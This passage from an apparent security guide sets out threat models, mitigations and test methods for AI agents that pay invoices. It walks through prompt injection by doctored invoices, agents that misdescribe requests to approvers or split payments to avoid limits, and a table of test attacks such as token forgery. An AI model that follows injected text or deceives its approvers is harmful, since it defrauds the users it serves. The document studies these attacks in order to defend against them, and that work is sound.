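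Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the gateway that runs outside the agent's host, does control actions. Before each tool call it checks who is asking and whether that person may do this:

- **Identity.** Every user message carries an HMAC that covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a single-use value. A tool call must refer to the latest verified message, so text claiming that the owner has approved something carries no authority.
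- **Policy.** The gateway checks the user's role, then arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and then the rate of calls. The agent can neither read nor change these rules.

Kodathala covers forged identities, replayed messages and agents that try to rewrite their own permissions. It excludes an owner's bad but authorised decisions, a compromised gateway, tools that bypass the gateway, and permitted calls that cause harm in combination. Identity checks also can't stop injected text from triggering actions under the user's authority. Only the argument and rate limits constrain those actions. The doctored invoice is an example, because Ana really is the user who asked for a payment.

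Kodathala's banking test of the gateway used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's tasks. Two models attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked them all. Kodathala credits the gateway's list of known payees and notes that any policy layer with the same list would have blocked the calls. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model had completed an attack without the gateway, so the test is better evidence that the list works as designed than that it prevented losses.

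### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives another invoice example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so detecting the problem requires knowing both what went into the file and what the user asked for.

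Their monitor therefore tracks where data came from. If an agent writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file's recorded ancestry L must include the ancestry of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The monitor can't judge the file only by the data it came from, because genuine totals also come from raw rows. It must also check how the agent derived the file. If the records are incomplete, it reports "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In tests, it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the rate at which one agent carried out harmful actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

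An agent can misuse a valid credential by splitting a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) simulated this tactic. The splitting always worked when the system only checked each piece separately, but never when the system also limited the total over ten minutes.

A monitor that sees only one run of an agent can't catch some combinations of permitted actions. Suppose Ana lets her assistant tell suppliers when she will pay, but doesn't want them to learn her bank balance. For the same invoice, the assistant offers to pay on Monday when her balance is high and on Friday when it is low. Each message looks ordinary on its own, but a supplier who learns the pattern can tell when she is short of cash.

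Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, state the rule that this breaks. For any two runs t and t′:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the stated purpose and other ordinary inputs, hi is the sensitive information available to the agent, and D selects the part of hi that is allowed to affect the agent's message. α(obs) is what the message discloses for the purposes of the policy. If two runs match in everything that is allowed to affect the message, they must disclose the same thing.

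A single run always satisfies the rule, because it matches itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag anything, however good the model or the monitor is. To catch violations, the monitor has to compare runs or accept false alarms, and none of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs. It would be easier for Ana not to show her balance to the agent that writes to suppliers.

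Other combinations are visible within one run. In 22 of 60 test runs of a live agent, separately permitted disclosures together revealed more than the user had consented to. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the disclosures in combination eliminated the failure.

### Binding the approval to the payment

European payment rules require a payer's authentication code to be linked to the amount and payee that the payer sees. Kodathala and colleagues extend this to every argument of an agent's tool call. Their gateway writes the call in a standard form, hashes it, and shows the user a card generated from the call itself. A passkey on the user's phone signs a challenge that includes the hash, and the gateway then executes only the stored call. If the agent changes the account number after approval, the altered call doesn't run.

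In scripted attacks, changing a call's arguments after approval always worked when the approval covered only a session and never worked when it covered the exact call. Of the eight approval mechanisms in agent software that Kodathala and colleagues could measure, four lacked this protection and let someone change what ran after the user had approved it.

Who writes the text on the card also matters. In tests with no human approvers, a dishonest agent that described its own request got 54% of attacks past a simulated approver that compared the card with the task. When the card was generated from the call instead, 3% got past. But the generated card also included the agent's explanation, and a simulated approver that trusted the explanation let through 54%. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the generated card.

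Ana's authorisation server already shows the payment on its own page and puts the exact account in the token. With the doctored invoice, that binding would only ensure that the attacker got exactly the payment Ana approved. Kodathala and colleagues' threat model excludes harmful actions that a person knowingly approves. The most useful part of their card for Ana is a warning when the recipient is new. The page should also show the account number, not only the name. Kodathala and colleagues found a sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol that displayed a name chosen by the merchant, although the approval was tied to a separate identifier, so two payees could look the same.

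### How well people check

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| The prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
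| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Exact arguments helped, but people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had only 12 decisions to make.

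Letting people write rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem of agent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one by one accepted 40.3% of the excessive actions they saw. Policies that participants wrote blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than one-by-one approval in the study's initial sample of 94 people.

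Two papers support NIST's warning about too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An attacker can exploit this by making the agent send many requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even with limits on the number of requests.

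Ana's server should therefore warn her only about new or changed accounts. In a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, Kodathala and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. This is weak support, because the ranking changed under other assumptions. A better reason is that the doctored invoice works only if Ana misses the changed account number.

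### Filling in the fifth row

A reviewer should doubt the label "prevented" in this row. A narrow scope limits the loss, and an approval page gives someone a chance to notice the problem, but neither can establish what the principal wanted. The row therefore needs a third label, "limits", alongside "prevents" and "detects". It should also give the largest loss the grant allows and name the person who judges whether the action is right. If that person is the principal, the evidence column should include how often people miss unsafe requests.

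For Ana, the server can compare the account in each request with her saved suppliers. This check has to run outside the model.

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a valid credential | Limits: each approval covers one payment, to one account, for a fixed amount. Prevents: the server refuses any account that isn't on Ana's supplier list. To add or change one, she phones the supplier on a number she already has, then confirms on the server's page. Detects: Northside Paper asks where its money is, perhaps weeks later. | A list of known payees blocked all seven attacker-directed calls in Kodathala's test, and one legitimate payment. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24% to 55% of unsafe requests, so Ana's click is weak evidence by itself. No tests yet of Ana's own approval page. | Ana can lose the full amount of any payment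 she wrongly approves: $500 here, more on a larger invoice. She can save a false account if she skips the phone call. A listed supplier can overcharge her. Permitted actions can still combine to reveal private information. Assumes that the agents can't edit the supplier list (the server's operator) or pay by another route (the assistant's developer). |

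## Testing whether a mitigation holds

Nobody has yet tested Ana's own system, so all five rows of her matrix lack such a test in the evidence column. The column currently contains a mathematical proof, experiments on other people's software, and a study of volunteers. A reviewer needs to know what each kind of evidence can support, because "tested" could mean anything from an afternoon reviewing a specification to months of attacks.

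| Kind of evidence | What a pass shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a specification | The rules require the check | That anyone's software performs it |
| Formal modelling | No attack exists within the model | That the model matches the software or includes the right attacker |
| Attack suite | The software resisted these attacks | That it resists others |
| Fuzzing (random or altered input in bulk) | The software rarely accepts the kinds of bad input the fuzzer makes | That it resists input somebody designed |
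| Running agents | What these models did in these tasks | What another model, or a hijacked one, would do |

### Reading a specification

Dantuluri and Sundi examined four widely used ways of building agents to see whether each one, as supplied, stops the four threats in their model. Their methods differed:

| Software | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | Stops none of the four |
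| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Stops none |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | Stops none |
| MCP, July 2026 authorisation rules | Read the specification | Partly stops token theft and replay |

The LangGraph result is the firmest because Dantuluri and Sundi watched the forbidden tool calls go through. They sensibly used a script instead of a language model, since they were testing whether the framework blocks a bad call, not how often a model makes one. They also cite independent work by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion. None of the first three products claims to be an authorisation system, so in practice developers have to supply the checks themselves. If Ana's assistant runs on LangGraph, her reviewer learns that somebody must have written a check, but not whether it works.

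The ratings in the MCP row depend on judgement. Dantuluri and Sundi rate the same MCP specification in two tables. In the table on what each standard covers by default, they rate key rotation and revocation as partly covered and audit as not covered. In the table on what each standard can provide, they put rotation and revocation out of scope and rate audit as partly covered. They invite readers to check individual cells, and a reviewer who relies on a cell should check it.

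Reviewers can also learn little from a specification about what people deploy. H. Zhou and colleagues, whose field study Dantuluri and Sundi cite, measured 7,973 live MCP servers and found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw. Ana's reviewer can learn from the rules that the payment tool should check a token's audience, but someone has to send it a token meant for another tool to find out whether it does.

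### How A2ABreak reads a specification

Lotfi and colleagues made the reading systematic. Their tool, A2ABreak, found the A2A flaws behind several of Ana's risks, including the loss of her identity between companies. It works in five steps:

1. Language models extract 929 statements from the A2A specification, in one pass for definitions and another for rules. They then check each statement against the original text.
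2. A program keeps the 283 statements that describe how an exchange can move from one state to another.
3. Models and ordinary code merge these into a *finite-state machine*, which is a map of the possible states and the permitted moves between them. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions.
4. Models search the map for moves that lack a safeguard. Five runs produced 17 candidate flaws.
5. A further check tries to refute each candidate, mainly by looking for a rule that already prevents it. Three of the researchers then review the survivors.

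The automatic check rejected one candidate and accepted 16. The researchers confirmed 11 of those, rejected four as false alarms and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, the tool's *precision* (the share of reported flaws that are real) was 11/15, or 73.3%. Reviewing a finding took about 15 minutes or less, which is worth spending to remove the false alarms. One full run of the tool cost about $41 in model fees.

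Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with *recall*, the share of real flaws that the tool finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 84.6% with a precision of 73.3% implies 100% recall, but true recall can't be measured because nobody knows how many flaws A2A has. The score counts a flaw as missed only if A2ABreak proposed it and then wrongly rejected it, so a flaw that never came up in any of the five runs doesn't lower it. The precision figure is useful to a reviewer, but the F1 score is best ignored.

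Some evidence suggests that the map can be incomplete. When Lotfi and colleagues tried their method on 14 other protocols with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even with lenient name matching. If the A2A map has similar gaps, the tool would miss any flaws in the missing transitions. A clean result from such a tool would therefore be much weaker evidence than a flaw it finds.

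The map still seems worth building. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine in two runs. All nine failed the refutation step, mostly because the specification already ruled them out.

For three of the 11 flaws, the researchers built formal models. They used Alloy, which checks every case up to a chosen size, for two and TLA+, whose checker explores every reachable state of a finite model, for the third. All three models gave the result already described for identity loss: the attack worked despite A2A's existing protections, and the proposed fix stopped it. The evidence for the other eight flaws comes only from the tool and the researchers' review. The researchers leave reproducing the flaws on running agents to future work.

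### What a proof covers

Lotfi and colleagues use models to look for attacks by participants who obey the rules. Most formal work on protocols instead assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker on the network. Tamarin is a common tool for this work. Given a description of the protocol, the attacker and the desired property, it helps people construct either a proof that the property holds or an attack. A proof can cover an unlimited number of participants (*Oblivious Digital Tokens*, 2025). Researchers have applied Tamarin to TLS 1.3, 5G and the EMV standard for card payments.

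A Tamarin model consists largely of rules that remove some facts and add others. Here are two simplified versions of a rule for Ana's payment:

```
Rule A:  Token(ana)               -->  Token(ana), Paid(500)
Rule B:  Token(ana), Unused(ana)  -->  Token(ana), Paid(500)
```

Rule A puts the token back after each payment, so the tool can apply the rule twice and report an attack. Rule B also removes the fact recording that Ana's approval is unused. If each approval creates only one such fact, no sequence of steps leads to two payments on the same approval, and the property holds.

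But Rule B assumes a single record of unused approvals. If Ana's payment tool runs as two copies with separate databases, she still pays twice even though the proof is correct. A reviewer who sees "formally verified" in a matrix should ask for the model's assumptions and the exact property that was proved.

Some agent protocols now come with formal security proofs. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes AITH, Chen's protocol for delegating authority to agents, which has five security theorems verified in Tamarin. The protocol let agents carry out 79.5% of actions by themselves, referred 6.1% to a person and blocked 14.4%. The theorems can't establish whether the blocked actions should have been blocked. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform whose protocol for proving which software and model an agent runs was also verified in Tamarin.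 The Tamarin model leaves out availability, because an attacker who controls the network could drop every message. That omission is reasonable, but it means a threat matrix can't cite the proof as evidence of protection against denial of service.

A proof also covers only the protocol as modelled, and small additions to that protocol can make it insecure. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016) found four attacks, confirmed them on real implementations, and proved a corrected version secure. The proof doesn't extend to OpenID Connect, which adds a sign-in layer to OAuth. *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API* (2019) studied a version of OAuth for banking and found attacks on several OAuth extensions, including PKCE, which uses the secret that Ana's assistant generates before it opens her browser.

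A more recent case matters directly to agents that use several tools. According to University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* (2026), researchers there found a new class of attack in 2025 while analysing a protocol called OpenID Federation. It also affected OpenID Connect, which people use to sign in with Google, Apple or Microsoft accounts. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, explain how it works. Suppose Ana's assistant also uses another tool, whose authorisation server belongs to an attacker:

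1. The attacker's server registers the assistant under the same client name that it has at Ana's server. It also publishes the token address of Ana's server as its own.
2. The assistant logs in at one of the attacker's other addresses, such as the one for revoking tokens. To do this it signs a statement that names the intended recipient, and many standards allow it to use the published token address as that name.
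3. The address belongs to Ana's server. The attacker forwards the statement there and passes as the assistant.

DPoP doesn't help, because the attacker can ask for new tokens in the assistant's name. The attack works only if the assistant uses the same signing key at both servers. Würtele and colleagues recommend that the assistant name the server's own identifier as the only recipient in the statement it signs. Ana's developers can check this by connecting the assistant to a test server set up like the attacker's and reading the signed statement. A fuzzer aimed at her server would probably miss the problem, because every message in the attack is well formed.

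A successful proof in the University of Stuttgart's model of the web rules out only attacks the model can express, though the university describes such a proof as ruling out even attacks that are inconceivable today. The model is unusually detailed, however, and has revealed new attacks on protocols that researchers had already analysed with other models.

The software can also differ from the protocol. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) quotes researchers who found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017) replied with another passage from the study, in which the researchers report that the bugs were where verified parts connected to other components, and that eight months of searching found none in the verified protocols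 themselves. For Ana, these connections would include the code that reads a token from a web request and the code that communicates with her bank.

Most designs have no proof, mainly because writing a model takes considerable expertise. *MASTA* (2026) aims to reduce the expertise needed by using a team of language-model agents to turn a written protocol into a Tamarin model. If the agent that extracts the security requirements misses one, a valid proof won't cover that requirement, so a person should still compare the list of properties with the matrix.

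### AIP's 600 attacks

To evaluate AIP, Prakash tested running code, trying six kinds of attack 100 times each against AIP, against plain signed JWTs and against a system with no signatures. The unsigned system did not reject any of the attacks.

| Attack | What the test did | AIP rejected | Plain JWT rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope widening | Called an email tool with permission only to search | 100 | 100 |
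| Depth violation | Delegated a second time under a limit of one | 100 | 0 |
| Expired token | Presented a token 60 seconds after expiry | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong key | Checked a token against an unrelated key | 100 | 100 |
| Empty context | Delegated without giving a purpose | 100 | 0 |
| Altered token | Changed a character in the token | 100 | 100 |
| Total | | 600 of 600 | 400 of 600 (67%) |

Every result is 0 or 100, as expected from code that always gives the same answer to the same input. A token that expired a minute ago fails the expiry check every time. For most of these attacks, the other 99 attempts add almost no information, so the 600 attempts amount to about six observations.

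Repeating a test is useful when something changes between runs. The altered-token test may be worth repeating if it changes a different character each time. A 64-byte Ed25519 signature takes up 86 characters in a JWT, but the last character carries only two bits of it, so a lenient decoder will read 16 different final characters as the same signature. If Ana's tool recorded used tokens by hashing their text, someone could change that character and make a used token look new. Even a hundred changes in the middle of the token wouldn't reveal this flaw. Repeats also help when the result depends on timing, for example when two copies of the payment tool receive the same token almost at once.

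AIP outscores plain JWTs only because of the depth and context tests. A plain JWT has no standard field for either, so a verifier has no rule to enforce. These tests show that AIP has two features that plain JWTs lack, which was already clear from its design. Without them, both systems score 100%. The 67% score for JWTs reflects the choice of tests more than the security of JWTs, and it would have fallen to 50% if Prakash had added two more tests of features peculiar to AIP.

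In *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Prakash (2026) repeats the 100% rejection rate and adds that standard JWT deployments can't detect those two attacks. That claim depends on the word "standard", because a JWT can carry a depth limit. AIP's own compact format is a JWT with a required `max_depth` field, and Niyikiza's tokens keep the JWT format while enforcing a depth limit along a whole chain. A developer needs an agreed field and a verifier that checks it.

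AIP's context rule is also easy to satisfy. As written, it rejects only an empty purpose field, so an agent can hide its reasons by entering "task".

AIP's separate scope tests are more informative. The verifiers in both Python and Rust rejected all 100 attempts to add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry time, which is decent evidence that the code applies the subset rule to those fields. The evaluation ran on a single machine, and AIP has not yet been compared with a real OAuth 2.1 system. A fair matrix entry would be "rejects expired, altered and over-broad tokens in the designer's tests" rather than "600 of 600 attacks blocked", because the suite left out several attacks that AIP is known not to stop, such as replay of a live token.

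### The broker and its tests

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that stands between agents and tools, and then attacked it. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token, narrower than the first and tied to the recipient's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature, revocation, the caller's identity and the token's restrictions, and logs the delegation chain. Revoking a token also revokes its descendants. The program is about 160 lines of Python and signs tokens with an HMAC, which is safe for a broker that checks only its own tokens.

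The first test compared the broker with a "default runtime" that gives every agent one broad credential and lets the model decide what is allowed. The runtime failed against all four threats, and the broker blocked all four. The runtime's failure was certain in advance, because the test assumes that an attacker controls the model, which is the runtime's only defence.

The 11 attacks on the broker's own design are better evidence. Sorted by Ana's rows, they are:

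| Row | Attacks on the broker, all unsuccessful |
|---|---|
| Forgery | Make a token from scratch; sign one with a guessed secret; loosen a restriction; tie a stolen token to another agent |
| Replay | Use a stolen token unchanged; use an expired token; use the child of a revoked token |
| Scope inflation | Strip out restrictions; ask for a wider scope in an exchange; delegate someone else's token; include a restriction the broker can't read |
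| Impersonation | None |
| Misuse of a valid credential | None |

Unlike AIP's repeats, these are 11 different attacks, and several target mistakes that developers make, such as ignoring a restriction the program doesn't understand. Two gaps matter to Ana. None of the replay tests has the rightful agent present its token twice, and the broker's four checks don't include a record of used tokens, so the broker would probably let her second $500 through. The misuse row is also empty, and the broker's earlier success against the confused deputy covers only misuse outside the token's scope.

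In a twelfth test the attack succeeded, because an attacker who can present the victim's workload identity can use the victim's stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi call this a stated assumption rather than a flaw, which is fair for a paper about brokers. In a threat matrix it belongs under residual risk, with the name of whoever protects workload identities.

In a simulation of 2,000 random delegations in an invented environment, a compromised sub-agent under the broker could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions. These were exactly the actions in the task it had received, while with a broad bearer token it could reach all 8,100. Both numbers depend on the simulation's settings, since larger tasks would have raised the 1.5 and a larger environment would have raised the 8,100. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasise that reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment.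 For Ana, the result means that the broker allows nothing beyond what the token permits.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells an agent-security product called LLM Shield, and their paper devotes a section to it. The tests used the small broker, while the product relies on different identity and policy software, so the results aren't evidence for the product. VotalAI hasn't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The researchers haven't yet connected the broker to any of the four frameworks or run it with a live model. The results may still be right, but an independent test of released code would deserve more weight.

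### Zero failures in 200,000

The broker's most impressive number comes from fuzzing. Dantuluri and Sundi sent it 200,000 random and altered tokens, and it accepted none.

Statistics gives a simple way to interpret a run without failures. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

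(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. The first two rows below use the exact formula because n is too small for the approximation.

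| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |

For the broker, the bound is about 1 accepted token in 67,000. AIP's 600 attempts don't support the 0.5% figure in the table because they weren't independent.

The bound applies to tokens like the ones the fuzzer made. Suppose the broker's developers had accidentally cut its authentication code to 32 bits. A random guess would then succeed about once in 4.3 billion attempts. 200,000 guesses would have a 99.995% chance of finding nothing, so fuzzing would almost certainly give the same result as it would for a full-length code. But an attacker who could query the broker at its full speed of about 390,000 decisions a second could try every possible code in about three hours.

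An attacker who understands the system chooses inputs deliberately. If Ana's tool let a token choose its own algorithm, one carefully made HS256 token would succeed every time, but a fuzzer making random changes would almost never produce it and would measure a failure rate close to zero. Security against an attacker depends on whether any forgery works and how hard it is to find, and 3/n measures neither.

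Fuzzing is still worth doing because it takes little effort and finds careless errors. If a parsing bug let through one altered token in 1,000, a run of 200,000 altered tokens would trigger it about 200 times. The results belong in the matrix as evidence about parsing, not cryptography.

Evidence about attackers has to come from people attacking the system, as they did in Uchibeke's contest. Their attempts weren't independent, since contestants learn from failure, but that makes their lack of success against the restrictive policy more convincing. Defences against prompt injection have often stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who studied them first.

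### Running the agents

Scripts are the right way to test what a hijacked agent can do, because a script can send any request an attacker might want. Testers need a live model to discover what they didn't think of. For example, testing Kodathala's gateway alone would not have revealed the route around it through the runtimes' own tools.

Few of the published designs have security tests of this kind. Prakash ran AIP ten times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those runs measured delay. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, which is too little to justify leaving the checks out.

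Testers can also use the rule of three to choose the number of runs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate p, they need about 3/p runs, or 300 if it occurs once in 100 runs. They need far fewer for common behaviours. At the 58% rate that Xu and colleagues found for repeat requests after a lost acknowledgement, four runs have a 97% chance of including at least one.

These numbers apply only to one model with one prompt and one kind of task. When the company behind Ana's assistant switches to a new model, the old runs no longer measure the system in use, but the scripted tests of the payment tool remain valid until someone changes the tool.

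### One test for each row

Ana's tests should run against a copy of her real system, including both copies of the payment tool, connected to a test bank. Testers should look for payments in the test bank's ledger, because a tool can return an error after the money has moved. Each attack also needs a matching legitimate request that must succeed, because otherwise a payment tool that had crashed would pass every test.

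| Row | Attack | Pass | Legitimate request that must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Change a genuine token's amount to $5,000, label it HS256, and compute the HMAC with the server's public key as the secret. | The tool responds with a 401 and the ledger shows no payment. | The original token pays $500. |
| Replay | Have the bank pay but drop its reply. Let the live assistant recover by itself. Run this until it has asked to pay again at least ten times. | The ledger shows one $500 payment per approval, and the assistant gets the original receipt. | A new approval for next month's invoice leads to a second payment. |
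| Scope inflation | Ask the authorisation server to exchange the assistant's token for one that doesn't restrict the account number. | The server refuses. | The same exchange with the account number included gives the sub-agent its token. |
| Impersonation | Add a second tool server with the same tool name and description, and list it first. Run 300 payments with the live agents. | The second server receives no requests. | The real tool receives and makes all 300 payments. |
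| Misuse of a valid credential | Email the live assistant an invoice from Northside Paper with a different account number in small print. | The server refuses the account before Ana can approve it, and the ledger shows no payment. | The assistant pays an unaltered invoice after Ana approves it. |

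## Rating the risk that remains and completing the matrix

The last column of Ana's matrix describes what could still go wrong in each row, but it doesn't rank the rows. If she can fix only one, she can't use the column to choose which. Designers and researchers judge remaining risk in several ways, and the same system can look safe under one method and alarming under another.

### Words and labels

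Prakash lists in words the risks that AIP leaves open, such as misuse within scope. A reader can check every entry against the protocol, and the list contains no invented numbers. However, it doesn't show how the risks compare. Replay of a live token and new ways to exploit the rule evaluator appear in the same column, although replay requires only a copied token and exploiting the evaluator requires real expertise.

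Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, use three labels. They deployed agents that check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product, and they define the labels strictly:

- **Prevention:** the attack can't succeed in any case that follows the rules.
- **Detection:** the attack may succeed for a while, but a defined check is certain to reveal it.
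- **Mitigation:** the control reduces the risk without guaranteeing either of the above.

Under the second definition, the nightly comparison of Ana's tokens counts as detection if the server's records are intact. Ana noticing a second $500 on her bank statement doesn't count, because she might not look.

| Threat | Label | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Detected, under a condition | Injected values that lead to a decision the policy also supports |
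| Identity and authorisation | Prevented | Roles that someone set up wrongly |
| Missing audit trail | Prevented | Anything the event records leave out |
| Tool abuse | Prevented | Harmful calls within the agent's permissions |
| Data leaving the permitted region | Prevented | Every step except the one that sends data to the model |
| Actions that avoid policy checks | Prevented | Any tool call that goes around the gate |

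Guda and colleagues label five of their six threats "prevented", while four of Prakash's seven adversaries had nothing in the "prevented" column. Most of the difference comes from how each paper defines a threat. Guda and colleagues count tool abuse as prevented but list harmful calls within the agent's permissions as a remaining risk. Prakash says almost the same about scope widening. A label therefore means little without the cell next to it.

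Their deployment also shows that a small remaining risk can be serious. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the reasons it actually used. If injected text changes a decision, the lender may already have sent a false explanation, even if nobody stole anything. An impact rating therefore has to include breaches of legal duties as well as financial losses.

### Low, medium or high

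Anbiaee and colleagues rate likelihood and impact separately, following guidance from NIST. These are their criteria in brief:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| High | A serious design flaw, such as tokens that never expire, which attackers can reach through public interfaces | Large-scale data theft, unauthorised commands across agents, or losses at several organisations |
| Medium | Partial protection; the attack needs a user's participation or some existing access | A limited leak or a task done wrongly; one organisation can recover without a redesign |
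| Low | Strong authentication, enforced limits on permissions, continuous monitoring | A minor error that a rollback fixes at once |

They score the levels 1, 2 and 3 and multiply:

R = L × I

A result of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. They rated twelve weaknesses this way in four protocols, with four weaknesses for each stage of a protocol's life. The protocols were MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). In Agora, agents negotiate how to communicate by exchanging documents. ANP gives each agent an identifier that it can prove with a cryptographic key.

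| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation and set-up | Higher than A2A | Middle of the range | Higher than A2A | Low to medium |
| Operation | High | Medium | High | Mixed |
| Updates | High | Medium to high, with mostly local damage | High | Medium to high, but less risky than the others |

ANP does best at set-up because its identifiers are unique and hard to fake. A2A uses OAuth, which tends to confine damage to one agent. No protocol has low risk for every set-up weakness.

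Anbiaee and colleagues derived these ratings from specifications and design documents, because the protocols are too new to have useful incident records. Their experiment with two payment tools of the same name tested only one of the 48 combinations of weakness and protocol. The ratings also cover only what each protocol requires, so they leave out safeguards that a careful developer would add. They rated MCP "high" risk in operation partly because its tokens rarely expire, but Ana's expire in five minutes. She can use their method, but copying that rating into her matrix would be a mistake.

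### A score out of ten

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a numerical system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. It starts from a flaw's score under CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

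uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. A score of at least 9.0 is critical, at least 7.0 is high, at least 4.0 is medium, and anything lower is low.

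Suppose the doctored invoice has a CVSS score of 6.0, a figure invented for this example. Ana's system might get these factor scores under OWASP's rubric:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | Ana approves every payment |
| Tools | 0.5 | The agents can pay, but only within a strict scope |
| Natural language | 1 | Text drives the agents' plans |
| Context | 0.5 | The agents use a narrow set of outside information |
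| Unpredictability | 0.5 | The model varies, within firm limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show actions but not all the reasoning |
| Memory | 0.5 | It lasts for one session |
| Changing identity | 0 | Each agent has a fixed identity |
| Other agents | 0.5 | There are two known agents |
| Self-modification | 0 | The agents can't change their own set-up |

F is 4, so the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55. The score is 7.6 without mitigation, 6.3 with partial mitigation and 5.1 with strong mitigation.

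If the assistant could pay without asking Ana, autonomy would rise from 0 to 1 and the unmitigated score from 7.6 to 7.9. Both scores are high, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one band as equal. So removing the only human check on the payment hardly affects the formula's result.

The choice of M matters much more. Strong mitigation lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, a medium risk, so an assessor who picks "strong" can never report a high or critical risk. One who picks "partial" can never report a critical risk. OWASP assumes no mitigation by default and requires evidence that a strong mitigation works under real conditions. It describes the 0.67 floor as a provisional value that contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results. Until then, a reviewer should check M before the score.

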